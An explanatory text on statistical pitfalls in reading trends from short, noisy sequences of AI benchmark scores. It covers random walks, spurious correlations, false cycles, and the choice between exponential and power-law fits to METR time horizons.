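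Short sequences rarely show which model is right. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) examined how well time-series models distinguish random walks from other processes. As drift increased, each model misclassified random walks more often, most commonly as linear trends.

The choice of null model makes a large difference to p-values. The Mann-Kendall p-value of 0.00005 for eight rising scores assumes that every order is equally likely. In a random walk with no drift, each of the seven steps is equally likely to go up or down, so the chance that all seven go the same way is 2/2⁷, or 0.016, about 300 times the Mann-Kendall p-value. For five rising scores, the p-value goes from 0.017 to 0.125, which is no longer significant.

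Under the random walk, an analyst instead estimates the rate of growth as the total gain divided by the number of steps. The scores in between affect only the margin of error. For the late jump, the estimate is 10 points per step, the same as for the linear series, but the standard error is also 10 because a single step produced the entire gain.

### Why unrelated series can seem correlated

Two random walks can appear closely related even when they have no connection. The British statistician Udny Yule studied this problem in 1926 and called such results nonsense correlations. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) quotes him calling one high correlation between two time series "simply sheer nonsense".

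Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and fitted a straight line relating one walk to the other. A t-test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about five pairs, but it found one in roughly three-quarters of the pairs. The ordinary standard error was too small by a factor of about 5.6, so a t-statistic would have needed to reach 11.2 for significance instead of about 2. The false positive rate rose as they added more unrelated walks as explanatory variables, reaching 96% with five.

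Using the changes from step to step instead of the levels reduced the false-alarm rate with one explanatory series from 76% to 8%. *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, a teaching chapter from Reed College, gives a real example. Over 47 years, US income per person accounted for 94% of the variation in attendance at American League baseball games, but yearly changes in income accounted for 0.5% of the variation in yearly changes in attendance.

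Granger and Newbold regarded a low Durbin-Watson statistic (d) as a warning that the fitted equation is wrong, however high its R². According to the software company Estima, a well-known rule of thumb credited to Granger and Newbold is to suspect any regression whose R² exceeds d. The rule would have missed a typical false result in their own simulations with one random walk as the explanatory variable, where R² averaged 0.26 and d averaged 0.32.

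Neither collecting more scores nor using ranks solves the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that the Spearman and Kendall correlations of two independent walks stay widely spread however long the walks become. Their standard deviations settle at about 0.47 and 0.33, compared with about 0.49 for the Pearson correlation. With 2,000 observations, the usual test treats a Kendall correlation above 0.03 as significant, so it will nearly always find a relationship between independent walks.

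The same danger arises when analysts relate AI scores to something else that has been rising, such as the computing power used in training. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled public records on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. A line fits those seven fairly well, but Costa points out that the fit does not show whether computing power, better algorithms, data or changes in testing caused the improvement. Taking differences would leave only six changes to analyse.

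### How correlated errors narrow the intervals

The formula for a slope's standard error assumes that each score supplies independent information. If neighbouring errors are similar, eight scores contain less information than the formula assumes, and the confidence interval is too narrow.

For eight evenly spaced scores, if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the fitted slope varies about 1.6 times as much as the ordinary standard error implies. For a random walk without drift, the ratio is 3.1. Correcting for this would reduce a t-statistic of 3.96, as for the straight line through the doubling series, to about 2.4 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, both below the usual threshold of 2.45.

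The Newey-West method corrects the standard error by estimating how errors at different lags are related. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) explains that the method does not require assuming a particular form of autocorrelation. It does require enough data to estimate the relationship. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) used the method on monthly temperatures, averaging over lags of more than a year. Even so, the study simulated its test on artificial series with no acceleration and strongly correlated errors, then adjusted the significance thresholds. An analyst with eight AI releases can copy the simulation but has to assume how strong the correlation is, because eight scores are too few to estimate it well.

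AI scores have several sources of correlated error. Of the 71 main quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa argues that these are not independent replications, since they share tasks, procedures and model-fitting choices.

An error shared by every model leaves the slope nearly unchanged, but an error shared only by recent models, perhaps because the hardest tasks are unrepresentative, biases it. Adding more models of the same generation will not average that error out. Intervals can also be too narrow because an analysis treats uncertain inputs as known. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but cautions that its intervals ignore uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

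### Evidence from 53 technologies

The best test of the random walk comes from other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many records had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test reliably whether a single series was a random walk, so they pooled the evidence from all the series.

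They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, then repeatedly took a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts that they could compare with what happened. If the yearly shocks are independent, the average squared error, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly changes, should be

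(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past changes and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the variance. With five past changes, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten. Taking square roots, the typical error grows from about 1.5 yearly shocks to nearly 8.

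Actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that each year's change includes 0.63 of the previous year's shock. This implies a correlation of about 0.45 between successive changes, so years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. Some of this correlation may come from averaging costs over each year, which can itself create autocorrelation.

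It is more certain that the correlation is positive than that it equals 0.63. A weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies was only 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond stress that such short series give poor individual estimates. They therefore used one value for all technologies, while accepting that the true values probably differ. With 0.63, the model also described the distribution of errors well, although progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Using more past changes improved the forecasts, up to the 16 that they tested in detail.

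Based on 33 past changes in solar panel prices, the model forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013. It still put the probability that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price at about 5%.

Agreement between two forecasting methods adds less confidence than it may seem to. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. Their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so when one method was badly wrong, the other generally was too.

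The formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in an AI forecast. Suppose the time horizon doubles on average from one model to the next across eight evenly spaced frontier models, and a typical shock multiplies or divides the horizon by 1.5. The central forecast three steps ahead is an eightfold increase. The typical error is a factor of about 2.8 in either direction if the shocks are independent, and about 3.6 with Farmer and Lafond's correlation. A 95% interval would be much wider.

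The comparison is limited because Farmer and Lafond studied costs recorded every year, while AI developers release models at irregular intervals. A random walk for AI scores should therefore allow larger shocks over longer gaps. Farmer and Lafond also excluded technologies without significant improvement, so they measured forecast accuracy only for technologies already known to have improved.

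## Cycles, real and spurious

A cycle is a pattern that repeats at a roughly fixed interval, called its period. A yearly cycle in AI scores would mean that progress tended to be fast in the same months every year. A single surge, like the one in the late-jump series, is not a cycle because it does not repeat.

Release dates can make steady progress look cyclical. Suppose ability rises by one point a month and a developer releases a model every March and every April. The gains from one release to the next then alternate between 1 and 11 points because the gaps between releases alternate between 1 and 11 months.

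### Repetition in the autocorrelation function

The autocorrelation function gives the autocorrelation at every lag. For a series with a period of four steps, the autocorrelation is high at lag 4, where peaks line up with peaks, and low at lag 2, where peaks line up with troughs.

The scores 50, 60, 50, 40, repeated without noise, form a perfect cycle. After two full periods, or eight scores, the lag-4 autocorrelation is only 0.5, which is inside the rough noise band of ±0.69. The lag-2 value of −0.75 is just outside the band, but it shows only that high scores were followed by low ones, not that the pattern repeats. After three periods, the lag-4 value rises to 0.67 and the band narrows to ±0.57, so the test needs three periods to detect the repetition of a cycle of this length, even without noise.

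### The periodogram

A periodogram tests many possible periods by fitting a wave at each one:

y = c + A cos(2πft) + B sin(2πft)

where f is the frequency, or 1 divided by the period, and c, A and B are the values that fit best. The height of the periodogram at f can be expressed as the share of the variation in the scores that the wave accounts for. Eight evenly spaced scores allow four separate periods, of 8, 4, 2.7 and 2 steps.

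| Series | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2.7 steps | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Doubling | 55% | 24% | 15% | 7% |
| Tenfold | 34% | 29% | 25% | 12% |
| Late jump | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Pure noise, on average | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |

None of these series has a cycle, yet a single wave accounts for 65% of the variation in the linear one. In a periodogram, a steady rise looks like part of a very long wave, so analysts usually remove the trend first. In the late-jump series, each wave's share of the variation is exactly what would be expected from noise, and the shares in the tenfold series are close to that. The periodogram uses the same information as the autocorrelation function, and both are poor at detecting very fast growth.

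If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the p-value for a wave whose period was chosen in advance is (1 − P)^((n − 3)/2), where P is the share of the variation the wave accounts for and n is the number of scores. With eight scores, the wave has to account for 70% of the variation to reach the 5% level. If the analyst picks the best of the three longest periods, it has to account for 81%.

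### Uneven release dates

The ordinary autocorrelation function counts every gap between neighbouring scores as one step, even if one gap lasted two weeks and another nine months. The Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which astronomers use because weather and daylight interrupt their observations, uses the actual dates. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (VanderPlas, 2017) explains that the method is equivalent to fitting a wave by least squares at each frequency, and recommends including the constant c in each fit.

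Irregular dates can even help detect a cycle. VanderPlas describes a star that astronomers observed 280 times over five and a half years, about once a week. The periodogram showed that its brightness varied every 2.58 hours, because the irregularly timed observations caught the star at many points in its cycle.

Patterns in the observation dates cause false peaks in a periodogram. VanderPlas simulated 1,000 periodic stars, each observed 60 times at night over about six months, and the highest peak matched the true period for fewer than half of the stars. To find such patterns, an analyst can replace every score with 1 and calculate the periodogram of the dates alone. If a developer always releases models in March and April, this periodogram would have a strong peak at one year.

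The length of the record also limits precision, because a peak extends about 1/T to either side of its frequency, where T is the time from the first observation to the last. With six years of releases, the peak for a yearly cycle would cover periods from about 10 to 14 months. Adding more models within the same six years would make a real peak stand out more but would not narrow it.

### Why two or three periods can mislead

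Over a short record, a random walk can easily resemble a wave. Astronomers met this problem in a survey of 243,486 quasars, which are very bright galactic centres powered by black holes. They reported that one quasar, PG 1302–102, varied with a period of about five years. A periodic quasar might contain two black holes orbiting each other, but the record covered less than two periods.

*False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys* (Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues, 2016) compared how well a wave and a damped random walk, which tends to return to its average, fit quasar data. The data favoured the random walk by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, partly because the two peaks had different heights. The researchers then simulated 100,000 series from each of two random processes with no period. About one or two in 1,000 looked periodic, mostly with 1.5 to 2.5 apparent cycles. At that rate, a survey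 of this size would produce hundreds of false candidates.

*Supermassive Black Hole Binary Candidates from the Pan-STARRS1 Medium Deep Survey* (2019) supports the warning, noting that random variation of this kind can easily mimic about three cycles, especially when observations are sparse and uneven. AI release records are both sparse and uneven. Three repetitions may be enough to reject independent noise, as in the example above, but not to reject a random walk.

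### Waves made by smoothing

Researchers often smooth a noisy checkpoint curve by replacing each score with the average of several neighbouring ones. The smoothed curve rises and falls in waves even if the original scores are pure noise, which is known as the Slutsky-Yule effect.

*The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937) used digits from a Soviet government lottery to show that sums of random numbers can produce apparent cycles. Slutzky added up the digits ten at a time, moving along one digit after each sum, and plotted part of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. The two curves had similar waves. In *Slutsky Exercise*, Prescott has economics students produce apparent cycles the same way from 160 coin flips.

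The waves arise because neighbouring sums share most of their digits. Two successive sums of ten digits have nine digits in common, so their correlation is 9/10. For sums or averages of n scores, the correlation at lag k is (n − k)/n, falling to zero at lag n.

In normally distributed noise, upward crossings of the mean are on average 2π/arccos(r₁) points apart, where r₁ is the lag-1 correlation. This spacing is 4 points for raw, uncorrelated noise, about 10 for a five-point moving average of it, and about 14 for a ten-point average. Across the 143 evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints, a ten-point average of pure noise would therefore show about ten waves, each lasting about 14,000 training steps on average.

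These waves vary in length, but further processing can make them more regular. Slutzky also added neighbouring values in pairs twelve times, then took differences twice. With random input, this concentrates the variation around a period of about eight steps. An analyst who smooths a curve heavily and then looks for acceleration does something very similar, since acceleration is the difference between successive gains.

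Slutzky pointed out that the standard significance test for periodograms assumes independent observations, so it can wrongly confirm waves made by summation. Testing the unsmoothed scores is safer. If the analyst has to smooth them, a fair comparison is to remove the trend, shuffle what remains many times, and smooth each shuffled series in the same way. Shuffling after smoothing would destroy the correlation that produces the waves, making the waves look significant. Shuffling also assumes that the original errors are independent, which may not be true for checkpoints.

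### A wave made by a straight line

Fitting the wrong trend can also create a cycle. The straight line through the doubling series leaves these residuals:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Line | −21.9 | −6.5 | 8.8 | 24.2 | 39.6 | 54.9 | 70.3 | 85.7 |
| Residual | 22.9 | 8.5 | −4.8 | −16.2 | −23.6 | −22.9 | −6.3 | 42.3 |

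The residuals fall and then rise, like one cycle of a wave. A wave with a period of eight steps accounts for 82% of their variation. By the formula above, the p-value is 0.014, or 0.04 after allowing for a choice among three periods. The periodogram would therefore show a significant cycle in a series that simply doubles.

A ninth score would show whether the residuals repeat every eight steps. If they do, the ninth residual would be 22.9 again and the score would be 124, whereas continued doubling would give 256.

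### Daily and weekly rhythms in deployed models

Developers run their models on shared servers, and demand rises and falls with the working day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, suggest that a provider under heavy load might use methods that need less computation but lower the quality of answers, such as sending requests to a compressed version of the model. To look for this, they gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers scored an average of 0.63 out of 1.

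Tschisgale and Wulff's periodogram had six significant peaks, at 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20% of the variation, and the combined wave spanned 0.14 points. There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week, which should produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours instead. The observed peak at 21.0 hours matches closely, and they attribute the gap between 30.9 and 28.0 hours to limited resolution.

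The record spans 87 days, or 12 full weeks, which is long enough to look for a rhythm, but the evidence for one is weak. The significance threshold allowed a 5% false alarm rate at each frequency separately, and the periodogram had about 88 frequencies, so about four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in over a quarter of series with no rhythm. VanderPlas compares the problem to rolling dice. One die has a one-in-three chance of showing more than 4, but the chance that at least one of ten dice does is 98%.

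Sampling error also seems to explain nearly all the variation. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The variance implied by Tschisgale and Wulff's reported peaks is about 0.0069. They acknowledge that ten answers per time point left a lot of sampling noise, and propose testing other tasks and comparing hosted models with models run on a researcher's own computers, where a rhythm caused by server load should weaken or disappear.

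*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test of about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers. It tested 16 models from 17 to 31 August 2026, most of them once a day and the most expensive less often. Scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking, but no model's scores rose or fell consistently. Two weeks cover only two weekly cycles, too few to establish a weekly rhythm. The results also cannot reveal a daily rhythm, because the tests always ran at 2 a.m., the same point in any daily cycle.

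An earlier trial in July suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol's performance may have worsened within days, around the time of a change OpenAI reported making to the model. That would be a single shift in level, but in a short record it could be mistaken for the falling half of a cycle.

### Possible cycles in training and releases

Cycles are easier to test for during training because researchers can control the suspected cause. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model's parameters. If a developer repeatedly lowers and raises it, checkpoint scores might rise and fall with the same period. The schedule gives that period in advance, so the analyst needs to test only one frequency. If the effect is real, a second run with a longer learning-rate cycle should produce a matching longer cycle in the scores.

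The order of the training data could have a similar effect. The Pythia models all saw their training data in the same order, so if scores dipped at the same steps in models of different sizes, the data might be the cause. The dips would form a cycle only if they recurred at regular intervals, as they might if the same material was repeated.

The two studies of deployed models followed fixed sets of models, so neither establishes a cycle across successive releases. The records of releases are also short. Kwa and colleagues' original time-horizon trend covers about six years, enough for only three two-year cycles. With that trend's 12 models, a yearly cycle would be significant only if it explained about 53% of the variation left around a straight trend, even if the analyst had chosen that period in advance, so weaker cycles could exist undetected.

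### How a cycle can hide growth

A real cycle can make steady progress look like a stall. Adding a repeating pattern of 0, +10, 0, −10 to the linear series gives scores of 10, 30, 30, 30, 50, 70, 70, 70. The last three scores alone suggest that progress has stopped, but the underlying trend still rises by 10 at every step. From step 6 to step 8, the cycle falls from its peak to its trough, which cancels the trend's gain of 20.

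Comparing scores at the same point in the cycle avoids this error. The score rises by 40 in the four steps from the peak at step 2 to the peak at step 6, which gives the correct rate of 10 per step. A least-squares line through all eight scores has a slope of 9.0, which is close to the correct rate because the record covers two full periods.

Subtracting a cycle that does not exist can remove real growth from the scores. If an analyst fits an eight-step wave to the original linear series and subtracts it, the slope falls from 10 to 3.5. Fitting the trend first would prevent this in the linear series but not in the doubling one. Subtracting the false wave from the residuals in the table would reduce the last gain from 64 to 46, removing part of the acceleration. An analyst should therefore subtract a presumed cycle only if it has a cause outside the scores, such as a known training schedule.

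## Log scales, exponential growth and power laws

Taking logarithms solves most of the problems that the doubling and tenfold series caused in the earlier tests. The base-2 logarithm of a score is the number of doublings needed to reach that score from 1, so the logarithm of 8 is 3. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 64 to 128.

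### Semi-log and log-log charts

A semi-log chart has a logarithmic score axis and an ordinary time axis. For exponential growth, y = a·g^t, taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log y = log a + t·log g

This is a straight line in t with slope log g. The doubling series, for example, has base-2 logarithms of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7.

A log-log chart has two logarithmic axes. For a power law, y = a·t^k, the same step gives

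log y = log a + k·log t

This is a straight line in log t, and its slope is the exponent k.

An exponential, y = a·g^t, has a constant proportional growth rate of ln g (the natural logarithm of g). A power law, y = a·t^k, has a growth rate of k/t, which shrinks over time, so it bends downward on a semi-log chart. An exponential bends upward on a log-log chart.

### From a slope to a doubling time

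If b is the slope in base-2 logarithms per day, the score doubles every 1/b days. With natural logarithms the doubling time is 0.693/b, and with base-10 logarithms it is 0.301/b. For just two scores, the formula is

doubling time = days between them / log₂(later score / earlier score)

METR's January 2026 table lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a 91.4-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings, in the 986 days between the releases, an average of 151 days per doubling.

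A score that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year. The table applies this formula to the two-model calculation and to the lines METR fitted.

| Method | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to the full series since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 only | 151 days | 5.3 times |
| Line fitted to models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
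| Line fitted to models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Small differences in a short doubling time make large differences in yearly growth. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives a headline rate of about tenfold a year, based on a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. Its two underlying estimates are four months for models from 2024 and 2025, which is eightfold growth a year, and three months for models from 2025 alone, which is sixteenfold.

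Percentage changes in doubling time can also mislead. METR described progress as 20% more rapid when its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time fell by about a fifth, but the number of doublings per year rose from 2.2 to 2.8, an increase of 26%.

### How Kwa and colleagues built the original trend

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were varied software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours, seven were eight-hour research engineering problems, and 66 were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds. For each model they fitted the formula

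p = σ((log h − log t)·β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a task takes people, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Fitting the logarithm gives a twofold error the same weight at 2 seconds as at two hours, whereas a fit to raw minutes would depend almost entirely on the last few models.

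Under the same formula, the chance of success reaches 80% when (log h − log t)·β equals ln 4. If β is similar for all models, the 80% horizon is therefore a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, with a doubling time of 204 days. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models should succeed 80% of the time in 14 months on tasks they now complete half the time. That is two doublings, enough to close a fourfold gap. A sixfold gap would take about 18 months.

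The two series may have grown at different rates since then. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* finds the evidence for a recent speed-up more ambiguous at 80%, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's view that the two trends are very similar.

Kwa and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 for a line relating the models' average success rate on a task to the logarithm of the time the task takes people. This fit supports using human time as a measure of difficulty, but it does not test whether horizons grow exponentially. A line fitted over time to the logarithms of seven of METR's re-estimated horizons, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, has an R² of 0.96 and implies a doubling time of 138 days.

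### Why the doubling times disagree

The two-model calculation depends heavily on which models come first and last. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March version, but starting from it shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 116. The result also depends on measurement error in the last model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Using those limits instead, and starting from the March version, gives doubling times of 176 and 128 days.

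A fitted line also uses the models in between. In the seven-model fit, the second GPT-4 lowers the left end of the line to 2.1 minutes, so the line rises by 7.1 doublings over the period instead of 6.5. METR's fit for models since 2023 uses a somewhat larger set, and its interval of 107 to 161 days includes the 151 days from the two-model calculation.

The choice of window makes a larger difference. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4, horizons doubled about every 222 days, and the fit to the full series averages that slower period with the faster one since. If growth were exactly exponential and free of noise, every window would give the same doubling time. The shorter doubling times in later windows are the main reason to suspect a change of pace around 2024, but they are estimated from fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it covered only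 seven frontier models.

Changing the tasks also made the slope steeper. On METR's old task suite, the same two models had horizons of 5.4 and 289 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 151 on the new suite. The new suite had 228 tasks, including more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. It lowered the GPT-4 estimates and raised those of recent models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The full-series doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because the three oldest models kept their old estimates.

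The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share many tasks. The shift is therefore larger than the interval makes it look.

These differences matter most in forecasts. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about 22 hours at the end of 2026. A doubling time of 131 days gives 45 hours, and one of 89 days gives 124 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made early in 2026 from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. Soon afterwards METR published a very uncertain estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already half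 the year-end forecast.

According to Metavert, METR corrected its figures in March 2026, reducing Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12 and putting the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate, which inflates the longest horizons.

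*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major update in November. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. It also says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was about seven months. Four months is closer to the later fits for models since 2023, so a reported doubling time should include the period it was fitted to.

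### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Multiplying every time horizon by a constant c adds log c to each logarithm, so errors that scale all models' horizons equally leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

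An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short, but the available data were not enough to test this. If this bias halved the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and left GPT-4's unaffected, the true increase would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 131 days instead of 151.

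Kwa and colleagues think a similar error affected their results on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. Annotators guessed how long each SWE-bench problem would take, and their guesses were especially low for the easiest ones. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast.

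Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This can also change the slope of the line, because about 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 lie in that range. But it doesn't explain the recent speed. Doublings took 174 days each from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 60 minutes, and 113 days each from there to Opus 4.5, all above the 30-minute mark.

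### Telling a power law from an exponential

The simplest test is to plot the scores on a semi-log chart and a log-log chart and see which line is straighter. Over a short window, this test can rarely distinguish exponential growth from a power law. Suppose a score follows t^10, with t in years. Its relative growth rate is 10/t, which falls only from 1.0 at t = 10 to 0.77 at t = 13. The table compares this power law with an exponential that matches it at both dates, with both scaled to 1 at t = 10.

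| t | Power law | Exponential | Exponential ÷ power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 6.19 | 5.75 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 16 | 110 | 190 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 6,280 | 6.1 |

During the three observed years, the curves never differ by more than 8%, so METR's measurements, with their roughly twofold margins of error, could not distinguish them. At t = 16, three years after the window ends, the gap is still less than twofold. By t = 20, the exponential is six times higher.

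A high R² does not show that growth is exponential. A straight line through the logarithms of the four yearly power-law scores has an R² of 0.998, although the scores do not grow exponentially. A rising line can account for much of the variation in any steeply rising curve. The pattern of the residuals is more informative. Here they are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, as expected for a curve that bends downward. In noisy data, four residuals would rarely show this pattern clearly.

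A longer record gives a better test of which law fits, because doubling times lengthen under a power law but stay constant under an exponential. METR's doubling times shortened from about 222 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to 151 days between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the old task suite, they shortened from 203 to 172 days. This is evidence against a power law in calendar time, but it doesn't show that growth is exactly exponential, since other curves can fit the same data.

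The seven models since 2023 provide much weaker evidence on their own for choosing between an exponential and a power law. The exponential fit has an R² of 0.96, and a power law with t counted from the release of GPT-2 has an R² of 0.94. That difference is small for seven noisy estimates, and the power law's R² depends on the starting date.

### The zero of time

A power law needs a date at which t is zero. The full formula is

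y = a·(t − t₀)^k

where t₀ is the starting date. Moving it changes the exponent and the quality of the fit. The doubling series shows this without any noise. Its eight scores stay the same, and only the numbering of the steps changes.

| Step numbers | Fitted exponent | R² on a log-log chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| 10 to 17 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| 100 to 107 | about 72 | 0.9999 |

An exactly exponential series can look like an almost perfect power law, depending on how its time steps are numbered. The same problem occurs with real dates. A power law through GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's of 320 minutes has an exponent of 1.7 if t is counted from January 2023, 8.9 if it is counted from GPT-2's release, and about 3,400 if t is the calendar year.

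If the clock starts T years before the first score and s is the time since that score, a power law becomes a constant times (1 + s/T)^k. As T and k grow together, with k = cT, the factor (1 + s/T)^k approaches the exponential e^(cs). An analyst who lets the software choose the starting date can therefore always make a power law fit essentially as well as an exponential. A fair comparison must penalize this extra flexibility. Moving the starting date of an exponential adds no flexibility because it changes only the constant a.

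Power laws are more meaningful for loss curves, which track a model's prediction error during training, than for scores against calendar dates, partly because training steps and computing power have a natural zero. The choice of a zero date for AI releases is more arbitrary. GPT-2's release can't be the zero for METR's full series, because a rising power law starts at a score of zero and GPT-2 already had a time horizon of 2 seconds.

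Changing the unit of time has no such effect. Measuring in months instead of days multiplies every t by a constant, which changes a but not k.

### A warning from the study of distributions

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, criticized declaring a power law whenever points lie close to a line on a log-log chart. Their paper concerns distributions, which describe how often events of different sizes occur, such as small and large earthquakes. Only part of their criticism applies to growth curves.

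They recommend comparing a power law directly with plausible alternatives, and an analyst of AI scores should do the same. A power law always looks straight on a log-log chart, but many other curves look nearly straight there too, especially over a narrow range.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman object to fitting a power law by least squares on the logarithms of counts, because the points for rare, large events rest on very few observations and the estimated exponent can be badly wrong. They instead estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. This method treats the data as random draws from one distribution. A score sequence is a measurement that changes over time, so their formula for the exponent doesn't apply to it.

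Fitting a growth curve by least squares on the logarithms of the scores is reasonable if the errors are independent and multiply the score by similar factors throughout. METR's margins of error are roughly multiplicative. Independence is harder to justify, since models share tasks and methods.

### What log scales hide

A log scale can make large absolute gains look small. The time horizon rose by about 57 minutes from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 106 minutes from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. On a semi-log chart, the first gain is seven times as tall as the second, because it is 4.1 doublings and the second is 0.6. In the tenfold series, the last gain of 9 million is as tall as the first gain of 9. Someone who wants to know how much more work a model can take on may care about the extra minutes, which an ordinary scale shows better.

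A change in growth rate also looks modest on a log scale. Suppose a line rising at 45 degrees represents a doubling time of 196 days. If the doubling time falls to 131 days, the line steepens only to 56 degrees, but after two years the horizon is 3.6 times what the old trend would have produced.

A logarithmic chart is the right one for finding a change in doubling time. On an ordinary axis every exponential curves upward, so a reader can't tell by eye whether the doubling time is constant or getting shorter. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the shift in 2024 is easier to see on a logarithmic chart.

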